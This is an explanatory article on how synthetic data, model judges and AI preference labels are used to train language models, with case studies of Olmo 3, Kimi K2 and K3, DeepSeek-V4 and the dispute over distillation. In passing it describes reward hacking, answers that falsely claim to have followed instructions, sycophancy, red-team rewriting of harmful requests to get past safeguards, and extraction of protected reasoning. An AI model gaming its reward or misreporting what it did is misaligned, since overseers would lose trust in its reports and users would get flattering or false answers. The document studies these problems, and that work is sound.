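# Synthetic data, model judges and AI-made preference labels in the improvement of deployed language models

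## How a language model is trained, and where other models supply the data

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could follow a given text. It writes by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. Developers train the model in stages, each of which needs data, such as text to imitate, questions to answer, or judgements about which answer is better. Until about 2022, people produced nearly all of this data. Developers have since passed much of the work to other language models, or to earlier versions of the model they are training. Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote, wholly or partly. A model judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs, and the labels or scores it gives in place of a person are called AI feedback.

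Two published recipes show how much training has changed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned from the work of hired contractors. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and code for every stage. An invented request helps compare the two: "My ferritin came back at 9 and the lab's range starts at 15. What does that mean?" Ferritin is a protein that stores iron, and a reading this low usually means the body's iron stores have run down.

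### Pretraining

In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a large body of text and adjusts its parameters so that each token that actually came next becomes more probable. For example, the model learns what tends to follow the word "ferritin" from encyclopedia entries, patients' forums and medical papers. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this way. The team then trained it on a further 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" material, chosen to cover mathematics, code and general knowledge, and followed this with a shorter run on long documents. For the version with 32 billion parameters, these steps took about 47 of the 56 days of training.

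People wrote most of that text, but models helped produce some of it. Ettinger and colleagues used a model called olmOCR to turn academic PDFs into plain text. They also added example instructions and written-out reasoning to the midtraining mix to prepare for the later stages.

This first pass produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook by one of the researchers behind Olmo 3, gives an example. Asked to complete "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the properties of the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute made by training that base model further, answered in two sentences. A base model might well continue the ferritin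 question with another patient's question. All training after the first pass is called post-training.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, uses example answers. The developer shows the model a prompt with a good answer and applies the same next-token rule as before, except that only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. The model therefore learns to answer questions about ferritin rather than ask them.

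OpenAI used a screening test to choose 40 contractors for InstructGPT. One of them would have read the ferritin question and typed the reply a good assistant should give. The fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts. Most of the prompts in the project came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. For the first version, the contractors also had to write the prompts, because few people were sending instructions to a model that could not yet follow them.

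A model can now write both the prompt and the answer. Lambert's *Lecture 2* describes the usual procedure. Developers collect good prompts, often from people, and ask a strong model to write altered versions of them. The model might turn the ferritin question into one about a child's white-cell count and another about a thyroid test. The same model or another strong one then answers each prompt. Lambert estimates that this produces ten times the data or more. Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs in this way is a form of distillation.

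Olmo 3's reasoning version had about 2.27 million fine-tuning examples. For ordinary chat prompts, many of which real users had typed into chatbots, DeepSeek R1 wrote the reasoning and the answer. For programming tasks, another open model, QwQ-32B, wrote up to 16 answers to each prompt, and the team kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1, so models supplied both the answers and the means of filtering them. Other filters removed unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition and passages that named other developers. None of these filters would have caught a medical error in the ferritin answer. A program can run code and count words, but the judgment of whether 9 is a worrying result depended on DeepSeek R1.

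### Preference training and the reward model

Fine-tuning shows the model what to write, but not what to avoid or which of two acceptable answers is better. To teach those distinctions, developers use preference pairs, which are two answers to one prompt with the better one labelled. For example, answer A might explain that the ferritin result is low, that it points to depleted iron stores, and that a doctor should look for the cause, while answer B says that ferritin levels vary and recommends seeing a doctor. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time on 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

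Pairs say nothing directly about an answer that no one has compared, so the developer trains a second model on them. This reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. In its standard form it is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into that number. The link between numbers and choices comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

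P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is about 0.82. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.20 and the scores barely move. If the labeller chose B, which the model had given a probability of only 0.18, the loss is 1.70 and training pushes the two scores strongly towards each other. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the predicted probabilities, so a reward of 2.0 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

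Many developers leave out the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula, but an answer's score is now a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model in training and its probability under the starting version. Training then takes a single stage, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3 uses DPO.

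A model judge can supply the labels. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the preference data for Olmo 3 include 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 picked the winner and loser among outputs from a pool of 23 open models. The labels for another 125,000 pairs came from model size instead, with Qwen3-32B writing the "chosen" answer and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, writing the "rejected" one. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 used 200,000 pairs of this second kind. In the ferritin case, no person or model would have compared the two answers, so the label would be wrong if the small model happened to explain the result better. The method relies on this being rare. Ettinger and colleagues had a reason to use it, because further fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's answers made their model worse, while training on the same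 answers paired with bad ones improved it.

### Reinforcement learning

In the last stage the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The model in training is called the policy. The most common method among open reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, each receives a reward, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group average in units of the group's spread:

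advantage of answer i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose four answers about ferritin score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training raises the probability of every token in the first two answers and lowers it in the others. To keep the change small, the training objective offers no further gain once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, and it includes a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model as it was at the start of the stage. Older methods needed another large model to estimate how good an average answer would be, but GRPO uses the group's mean score.

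Dividing by the spread matters when the rewards come from a judge. If the four answers score 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, the advantages of the best and worst are +1.41 and −1.41. A difference of two hundredths, which may be only noise in the judge, then moves the policy as much as the large differences did in the first case. Lambert describes a variant without the division, and notes that it gives somewhat less weight to hard questions that only one attempt in the group solves. The policy learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal, so the Olmo team removes such groups.

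For a sum or a program, the reward can be verifiable, meaning that a test or an answer key determines it without any judgement. The ferritin question has no answer key, so OpenAI's reward model, trained on the contractors' rankings, would have scored the answers. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts with no human labels for this stage. Olmo 3's roughly 100,000 reinforcement learning prompts cover mathematics, coding, precise instructions and general chat, with a mixture of verifiable rewards and scores from a model judge. In both designs the policy learns from a proxy for quality, so it can find answers that score well without being good, a problem known as reward hacking.

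Training recipes have changed since Olmo 3. Lambert and Timbers (2026) report in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that several developers, including Xiaomi, DeepSeek and NVIDIA, now train specialist models and merge their skills into one general student. The student writes an answer and a specialist scores each token, a method called on-policy distillation. A medical specialist, if the developer had one, would score each token of the ferritin answer instead of rating the answer as a whole.

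### How developers put the question to a model judge

The same judge can label pairs, filter data or give rewards, and the form of the question affects its output. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common forms. A judge can score one answer, typically from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, either overall or separately for qualities such as accuracy and coherence. It can answer a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the sentence supported by the article?", which suits filtering. It can also choose between two answers, with or without the option of a tie.

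Scores are convenient for GRPO because a group of eight answers needs only eight scores, while comparing every pair would take 28 comparisons. But a small change in the wording of the prompt can shift the scores. Gu and colleagues cite work in which models agreed better with people when choosing between two answers than when scoring one. A choice doesn't establish whether either answer is good, since the better of two bad answers still wins. Some prompts therefore offer two kinds of tie, one for two good answers and one for two bad ones.

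A rubric breaks the judgement into a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt and often by a model. Lambert's *Lecture 7* reproduces instructions for a model to write 7 to 20 items per science question, with positive weights for what an answer should contain and negative weights for common mistakes. For the ferritin question, a short rubric might give 5 points for saying that the result is low and suggests depleted iron stores, 3 for naming likely causes, 3 for advising the reader to have a doctor find the cause, and −2 for telling the reader to start iron tablets without medical advice. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but also makes the mistake earns 6 of 11 possible points, or 0.55. The judge now answers several narrow questions instead of one broad one, but a person or model still has to choose the criteria.

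Any of these forms can include a reference answer, which is a known correct answer given to the judge alongside the one it is grading. The judge then mostly has to compare the two. A reference-free judge has to rely on its own knowledge of the subject, and if it wrongly treats a ferritin of 9 as normal, it will mark down the better answer every time the question comes up.

A developer can get the judge's verdict in two ways. In the older method, the developer ends the prompt with "The answer is:" and, instead of having the judge write a response, reads the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "A" and "B". If these are 0.60 and 0.20, A's share of their total is 0.75, and the developer can keep that figure as a graded label. It is now more common for the judge to write out its reasoning and then name a winner or a score. When the result serves as a training reward, such a judge is called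 a generative reward model. A program that extracts written verdicts has to handle different wordings. If it looks only for "Response 1 is better", it will miss "The better one is response 1" without warning.

### Origins, and the price of a label

The practice developed within about a year. In Self-Instruct, which Yizhong Wang and colleagues published in December 2022, a model expanded a small set of human-written tasks into a large set of instructions and answers. The same month, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* introduced the term "RL from AI Feedback", or RLAIF, for reinforcement learning on a model's preference labels. It replaced human labels for harmful outputs with a list of written principles. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues released MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 graded other chatbots. They instructed GPT-4 to ignore the order of the answers, their length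 and the assistants' names, so they evidently expected all three to influence its grades.

Synthetic datasets for fine-tuning grew quickly. Stanford's Alpaca, an early example from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens.

Lambert dates the real change to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and argues that weaker models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 were not reliable enough to generate or supervise training data. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, and Self-Instruct and Constitutional AI both came before GPT-4. GPT-4 seems to have been the first model that developers could trust across many kinds of task without building a special procedure for each.

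Cost also favours model labels. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. At these prices, the 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged for Olmo 3 would have cost between $125,000 and $1.25 million from people, and under $1,250 from a model. Lambert also passes on a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have less noise and more bias. Collecting more labels averages out the noise but reinforces the bias, because the bias repeats in every label. This may partly explain why, in Lambert's account, synthetic answers have largely replaced human ones in fine-tuning, while the leading laboratories still pay for human preference data and guard it as an advantage.

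### What the different kinds of evidence can show

A published training recipe shows what a developer did but rarely which part of it produced the result, because the developer changed many things at once. Few laboratories disclose as much as the Allen Institute.

Training experiments can isolate the effect of one kind of data. Ettinger and colleagues trained one model on a base set of 100,000 reasoning examples and others on the same set plus up to 100,000 examples of one other kind. Adding synthetic prompts with precise instructions raised the average benchmark score from 39.2 to 45.9. The score on an instruction-following test rose from 35.7 to 70.4, but the score on a coding test fell from 35.4 to 25.0. This is good evidence about that data on that model, but a larger model or a longer run may not show the same trade-off.

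Under the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry formula, if people prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time and B to C 80 per cent of the time, they must prefer A to C about 94 per cent of the time. Real preferences may not follow this pattern, and if most people prefer C to A, no set of scores can fit all three comparisons.

Tests of model judges compare their verdicts with human labels or an answer key to get an error rate on a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained keeps producing new answers, and training favours whichever ones the judge overrates. A judge that rarely errs on a test may therefore still be a poor source of reward.

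Only products in use give evidence about actual users, such as whether someone with a low ferritin reading understood it afterwards. But a company often changes the model, the interface and the instructions at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a result. Outsiders also mostly see the figures the company chooses to release.

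## What laboratories publish about their own training recipes

When a laboratory releases a language model, it usually publishes some account of how the model was made. This may be a fifty-page technical report, a shorter "system card" or "model card" that deals mainly with performance and safety, or a blog post. The laboratory chooses what to include, and outsiders can check little of it unless the laboratory also releases its data, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. Even so, the fuller reports describe some pipelines in enough detail to follow step by step.

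### Kimi K2: demonstrations from simulated tools and users

In July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot wanted it to work well as an agent, a model that completes tasks by using tools such as a calendar, a database or a command line. A model can learn this from complete, ordered records of the commands and replies in such tasks, but the Kimi Team (2025) point out in *Kimi K2* that such behaviour is rare in ordinary text. Real systems could supply examples, but they are costly to set up and often hold private data, so the team simulated most of what an agent would encounter.

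Suppose a patient asks a clinic's online assistant to explain a ferritin result and book a follow-up appointment. (The example is invented, but healthcare is one of the fields the team covered.) A demonstration of this task needs the clinic's tools, an assistant, a patient and a way to tell whether the assistant did well.

The team began with tool specifications, which describe what a tool does, what input it needs and what it returns. It took more than 3,000 from GitHub, where programmers had published them for real services, and generated more than 20,000 synthetic ones with language models. To make the synthetic tools varied, it divided broad categories such as financial trading and robot control into narrower uses, then created tools for each use. A clinic's tools, for example, might include one that fetches laboratory results and another that lists free appointments.

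The team then created thousands of agents by combining different standing instructions with different sets of tools. For each agent, the team generated tasks ranging from simple to complex, each with a rubric that sets out what counts as success, how a good agent would use the tools and what to check along the way. For the clinic, the rubric might require the assistant to fetch the result before commenting on it, explain that 9 is below the laboratory's range, and book a free slot.

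In the simulation, one model plays the patient, with a personality and writing style. The agent replies and calls its tools. A simulator stands in for the clinic's computers and keeps track of changes, so a slot the agent has booked stays booked. It also randomly makes some tool calls fail or only partly succeed. A model judge checks each trajectory (the full record of messages, calls and replies) against the rubric, and the team keeps only those that pass. This produced tens of thousands of demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning.

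Models therefore fill nearly every role in this pipeline, and an error in one can pass through the others. If the simulator accepts a booking without a patient number, the agent learns a habit that will fail in a real clinic. The judge is given only the transcript, in which the booking succeeded, and nothing outside the models checks the result. The Kimi Team acknowledges that simulations are imperfect, and for programming tasks it added real sandboxes, which are isolated computers that run the agent's code against test suites.

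For the rest of the fine-tuning data, Moonshot generated candidate answers with its earlier model K1.5 and several in-house specialist models, then had models or people filter them. This procedure resembles Olmo 3's, except that the teacher models Moonshot named were its own.

The team writes that the tool-use data brought "significant improvements", but it does not compare K2 with a version trained without the data. The team also wrongly states that K2 substantially outperformed all the models it was compared with on two tests of tool use. K2 scored 66.1 and 76.5, but in the team's own results, Claude Opus 4 scored 67.6 on the first test and GPT-4.1 scored 80.1 on the second. K2 still did well for an openly released model.

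### Kimi K2 as its own critic

After fine-tuning, Moonshot trained K2 by reinforcement learning. Many of the tasks had verifiable rewards, including mathematics, logic puzzles and software problems from GitHub with runnable tests. Model judges covered much of what such checks miss, such as whether a reply is "tactful". The team also found it needed a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, which suggests that it expected K2 to learn to make such claims if they earned a reward.

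The team also trained a judge to find factual statements that aren't supported by the material the model was given. If the clinic's assistant told the patient that ferritin had fallen since last year, but the record had only one reading, this judge should flag the sentence. For safety training, people wrote a first set of harmful requests. A model then rewrote them to get past K2's safeguards, K2 replied, and a judge decided whether the attempt had succeeded.

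For questions with no checkable answer, such as the original ferritin question, the reward comes from K2's judgments of its own answers. The team included preference data in fine-tuning so that K2 would start out as a competent critic. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to a prompt, then ranks them by comparing them in pairs against a mixture of rubrics. Some rubrics describe general values that Moonshot wants in its assistant, some are there to prevent reward hacking, and others were written by Moonshot's staff for particular kinds of instruction. K2 may weigh the rubrics against its own "internal priors", so even a reader who had every rubric could not predict every ranking.

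The team also keeps updating the critic during training, using fresh answers to problems with verifiable rewards. On a mathematics problem, for example, the answer key shows which of two solutions is correct, and the critic can learn to prefer the correct one. The team argues that the benefit carries over to subjective questions.

Updating the critic gives it a better chance of judging the policy's answers accurately as they change. It is less clear why training it to mark mathematics should improve its judgement on everything else. That training might help the critic detect an answer that treats 9 as higher than 15, but it would not obviously help it judge whether an explanation will frighten a patient, or detect an error about iron that the policy and the critic share because they are the same model. The Kimi Team reports no test of how far the skill transfers.

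K2's training rule differs from GRPO in one respect that matters when a judge gives the reward. For each answer in a group, the rule minimises

(r_i − mean of the group − τ × log(new probability / old probability))²

where τ is a constant that restrains change. The expression reaches zero when the logarithm of the probability ratio equals the answer's distance from the mean divided by τ. Take τ as 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration. An answer that scores 0.9 in a group with a mean of 0.6 then has a target ratio of e³, or about 20. An answer that scores 0.61 against a mean of 0.60 has a target ratio of only about 1.1. GRPO, which divides by the group's spread, gave these two answers almost the same advantage in the earlier examples. K2's rule would largely ignore the hundredth of a point. This protects against a noisy judge only if the rewards preserve how close the answers were. If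 a ranking became evenly spaced scores for first, second and third place, a near tie would look like a clear win.

Moonshot also set a length limit for each type of task and penalised answers that exceeded it. It mixed in hand-picked examples so that the model would not forget what it had learned earlier.

The team credits the whole scheme with improving K2's creative writing, reasoning and understanding of what users want. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on a public site where users vote between anonymous answers, based on more than 3,000 votes. But Moonshot published no run with the critic removed or replaced by a conventional reward model, so readers can't tell how much the critic contributed to that ranking.

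### What Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights, with a 47-page report, on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once. According to the abstract of the Kimi Team's *Kimi K3* (2026), reinforcement learning now covers general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. K2 answered without extended reasoning, so K3 also had to learn to work with a small or large thinking budget. Moonshot adds in its release notice, *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"), that it synthesised tasks on a large scale for general reasoning, general agents and coding agents.

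Xu (2026), in the Chinese article *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*, reports from the technical report that Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes, or practice environments, during training and evaluation. They came from about 1.5 million templates with different operating systems and software. A sandbox may spend up to 98 per cent of its life waiting for the model's next action. Moonshot freezes it during the wait, which frees its memory and processor, and can restore it in as little as 49 milliseconds. This makes it practical to keep a half-finished task open while a very large model computes its next step.

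The K3 figure is a running total that includes evaluation. For K2, Moonshot reported more than 10,000 sandboxes that could run at one time, so the two figures do not show a 5,000-fold increase. Moonshot has nevertheless shifted its emphasis towards environments in which software runs and returns real errors, though it still uses synthetic text. It trained K3 first on short passages and then on longer ones, and Xu mentions synthetic material that the company created to make the model search across a million tokens.

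It is unclear how much any of this contributed. Moonshot estimates that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much from a given amount of computing power as K2 did, but Kimi's launch post attributes the gain to changes in the network's design "together with refined training and data recipes", without separating the two. Independent tests support the claim that K3 is a strong model. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, in the newsletter codepointer, cites a score of 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, fourth of 580 models and behind Claude Fable 5 at 59.9. Those tests measure only the finished product, and Xu notes that Moonshot has not released all of the training data, the reward models or the full training pipeline.

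### DeepSeek-V4 gives up the scalar reward model

Moonshot made K2 its own critic for open-ended questions. DeepSeek went further with V4, a 2026 model family whose largest member has 1.6 trillion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), DeepSeek first trains separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. Each specialist goes through supervised fine-tuning on material from its field and then GRPO. DeepSeek then merges the specialists into one model by on-policy distillation.

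DeepSeek can use tests and answer keys to reward much of the specialists' work. For tasks that are hard to verify, it prepares prompts with rubrics and has the policy act as its own generative reward model. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to judge as well as to answer. This approach replaces the standard scalar reward model, which returns only a number.

The policy would generate a group of answers to the ferritin question. The same network would use the rubric to reason about whether each answer explains the low result and suggests a sensible next step, and then score it. In separate exercises, the network would be rewarded for judging well, which requires at least some verdicts the developer already trusts.

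A policy that also serves as a generative reward model can check a calculation or reread the question before giving a score, whereas a scalar reward model must produce its score in one pass. Training that improves the policy's reasoning may also improve its judging, and developers can inspect its written assessment when a score looks odd. But a separate reward model trained on people's choices may have different blind spots from the policy, so using one network for both removes a source of disagreement. Training can then reinforce the same error in both the network's answers and its judgments.

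DeepSeek presents the method as an improvement but publishes few measurements of this part. Its report does include many benchmark results, along with evaluations of Chinese writing, search, office work and programming. From the reasoning benchmarks, DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the best closed models by about three to six months. Training two models that differ only in the source of the reward, then having people compare their answers, would test the judge.

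### Claude's constitution, and what system cards disclose

Anthropic has published less about its pipeline than Moonshot or DeepSeek, but more about the values it wants the data to reflect. In January 2026 it released a new constitution for its model Claude. The constitution is a long essay, unlike the 2022 principles behind Constitutional AI, which were a list of short, separate statements. In it, Anthropic tries to explain the reasons for the behaviour it wants, so that the model can apply them to cases the document does not list.

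Anthropic explains in its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, that Claude itself uses the constitution to make several kinds of training data. Claude writes documents that help a model learn what the constitution contains, conversations in which the constitution might matter, and responses that fit the constitution. It also ranks possible responses by how well they fit it. The documents can serve as additional pretraining text, the responses as fine-tuning examples, and the rankings as preference labels.

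The constitution treats unhelpful caution as a real drawback in an answer. A Claude model ranking the two ferritin answers from the previous section should therefore place the one that explains the result above the one that notes that levels vary and recommends a doctor. Its reliability in doing so depends on how it interprets a long text with many competing considerations, and a later model then learns that interpretation along with the text. Anthropic does not state how many documents or rankings Claude produces, how many of them people check, or how the result differs from training on human labels.

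OpenAI's and Google's cards contain less on the subject. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, lists "AI-generated synthetic data" as a source, without amounts, alongside public documents, licensed data and data from users. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, lists public internet data, data from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. To reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, OpenAI also scored answers for it and used the score as a reward in training. It is unclear from the card whether a person or a model gave the scores.

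### The dispute over training on rivals' outputs

Moonshot named its own models as teachers, and Anthropic uses Claude to train Claude. Olmo 3 was trained on answers from DeepSeek R1 and preference labels from GPT-4.1. Training on the outputs of a competitor's model became the subject of a dispute between governments in 2026. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), many developers use the same technique to distil their own large models into smaller ones, and OpenAI has offered its business customers tools for doing so.

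OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, uses the term "adversarial distillation" for the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. OpenAI reported there that it had stopped a campaign to obtain its models' protected reasoning, the working that a model writes before its answer and that OpenAI withholds from users. It linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, observed that OpenAI did not offer hard evidence for this.

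OpenAI saw the earliest activity in the first week of July, and K3 was publicly available by 16 July, so material from this campaign can have contributed little to the version of K3 that Moonshot launched. The material could have gone into later models, and the dates don't rule out earlier collection that OpenAI missed.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information on such attempts through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, since at least April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that the amount of data taken from Claude had fallen by around 90 to 99 per cent, based on what the company called early evidence. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well Anthropic can detect the collection that still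 gets through.

On 20 November OpenAI set out its case at greater length in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The company treats such distillation as a safety issue because a student model can acquire a dangerous skill from its teacher without the teacher's safeguards. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises an experiment OpenAI used to support this argument. OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security work, some with the teacher's exact reasoning and some with high-level summaries of it. After fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, the students with the exact reasoning did better. OpenAI also reported that, in its internal tests, attempts to obtain protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

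The experiment gives OpenAI a reason to guard the reasoning more closely than the answers. But it compares two kinds of training data from the same teacher model, so it cannot show how much a laboratory with its own data and reinforcement learning would gain from using that teacher at all. O'Shei also objects to hiding the reasoning from competitors, because this hides it from customers who run agents. They pay for the reasoning and use it to notice when an agent is going wrong.

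The best public evidence of how Chinese developers use the outputs of American models comes from their own documents. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). They found that training on these outputs had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist staff to prepare the data.

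In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refining and scoring it, and then training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026 a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents on a programming problem, and trained a smaller model to write such plans.

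A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction of distillation is economic. A developer pays once for an expensive model's answer to a hard question and can then reuse that answer in training. This matters more to a company that cannot buy enough advanced chips, although distillation does not remove the need for them.

People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation contributes. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this and called it one factor among several, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called theft by distillation "part of the reason" for the rapid progress, in a remark quoted by the law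 and policy site Just Security. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American companies have recast as a security threat.

The documents Reuters found show that the practice is common, but not how much it matters. They mostly concern smaller models and particular skills. The 10,750 examples from the Shanghai project equal about half of one per cent of the number in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. A small set of good examples can still matter a great deal, especially early in training, when a base model has to learn what a worked solution looks like. The K2 and V4 reports, however, describe heavy investment in simulated environments, reinforcement learning and network design, none of which a company can copy by collecting answers. The companies that published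 these reports have a reason to stress their own inventions, just as American laboratories have a reason to stress what others took from them. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without a rival's outputs, but an accused developer has little incentive to publish one.

Microsoft reports that it trained MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model from June 2026, without distillation from other companies' models. If so, a developer with Microsoft's resources can make a reasoning model without such distillation, though this does not show how much time or money distillation would have saved. The claim also does not mean that people wrote all the data, since a company can still use its own models to write examples and grade answers.

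### What the reports leave out

An ablation is an experiment in which a developer removes one ingredient and trains again to see what changes. The reports contain few ablations of synthetic data or model judges. The Kimi Team compared rewriting encyclopedia text with simply repeating it during pretraining, but published no such test of the simulated tools or the self-critique, which are the more novel parts of K2. Repeating the last stages of training for a trillion-parameter model is expensive, and a company that has found a good recipe would rather use its computers for the next model, so the published ablations mostly cover ingredients that were less expensive to test.

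Laboratories usually leave out amounts too. Moonshot reports "tens of thousands" of tool-use demonstrations for K2 but not the size of the fine-tuning set they joined, and it does not break down K2's 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens into human and synthetic text. For K3, the company did not disclose even the total number of tokens, as Tencent Technology's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* ("Understanding Kimi K3's pretraining") points out. Readers therefore can't tell whether model-written text is a small part of the training data or the main part. Openly released weights do not help much, because they let outsiders run and test a model but do not include a list of its training data.

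It can be just as hard to find out which models a laboratory used. The Allen Institute named the model behind each kind of answer and label in Olmo 3. The Kimi Team names K1.5 as a source of fine-tuning answers for K2, but refers only to "a large language model" that rewrote pretraining text and "an LLM-based judge" that filtered the tool-use demonstrations. Both may well have been Moonshot's own models. Without their names, an outside researcher who finds unusual behavior in K2 cannot check whether the judge already showed it.

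## Theory: learning from a teacher's output and from one's own

A few mathematical rules describe how a student model learns from a teacher, whichever model is the teacher. They help explain why a student can imitate its teacher well and still make mistakes when it generates text on its own, and why a model's output can become less varied when the model trains on it repeatedly.

### Fine-tuning on a teacher's text

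Suppose a teacher and a student have both read the ferritin question and the start of an answer, "A ferritin of 9 is". Each assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The following figures are invented and combine all tokens other than "below" and "within" into one option.

| Next token | Teacher (q) | Student (p) | log(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "below" | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.41 |
| "within" | 0.02 | 0.30 | −2.71 |
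| anything else | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.22 |

The usual measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two versions:

forward KL = sum over tokens of q × log(q / p)

reverse KL = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the models agree. Here the forward KL is 0.29 and the reverse KL is 0.59. Forward KL weights each token by how often the teacher would write it, so "within" adds little to the total despite the student's high probability for it. Reverse KL weights each token by how often the student would write it, so "within" accounts for most of the total.

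Fine-tuning on a teacher's text minimises the forward KL, as Lambert shows. The loss on each token is −log p. Since the teacher chose the tokens, the average loss over many examples is the sum of q × (−log p), or 0.67 in this case. That sum always equals the teacher's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choice is (0.38 here), plus the forward KL (0.29 here). Training the student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so it can lower the loss only by lowering the forward KL. The same holds for whole answers, where the method is known as sequence-level distillation.

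This result assumes that the developer draws the teacher's answers at random. If the developer filters them, as the Olmo team did, the student moves towards the teacher's filtered answers instead.

The choice of divergence matters most when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. If the teacher opens half its answers by explaining the result and half by asking about symptoms, a student that always explains the result has a reverse KL of only 0.69. Its forward KL is infinite, because it gives no probability to an opening the teacher often uses. Minimizing forward KL therefore trains a student to cover everything the teacher might write. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, warn that a small student may then spread probability onto tokens the teacher would rarely choose, which can produce false statements. Minimizing reverse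 KL lets the student concentrate on a few of the teacher's likely answers, but its output then varies less, as they found in tests on news summaries. The best choice of divergence differed from task to task.

### Why small errors can grow

During fine-tuning, the student always continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own. If it makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it then has to continue a kind of text it never saw in training, which makes another mistake more likely.

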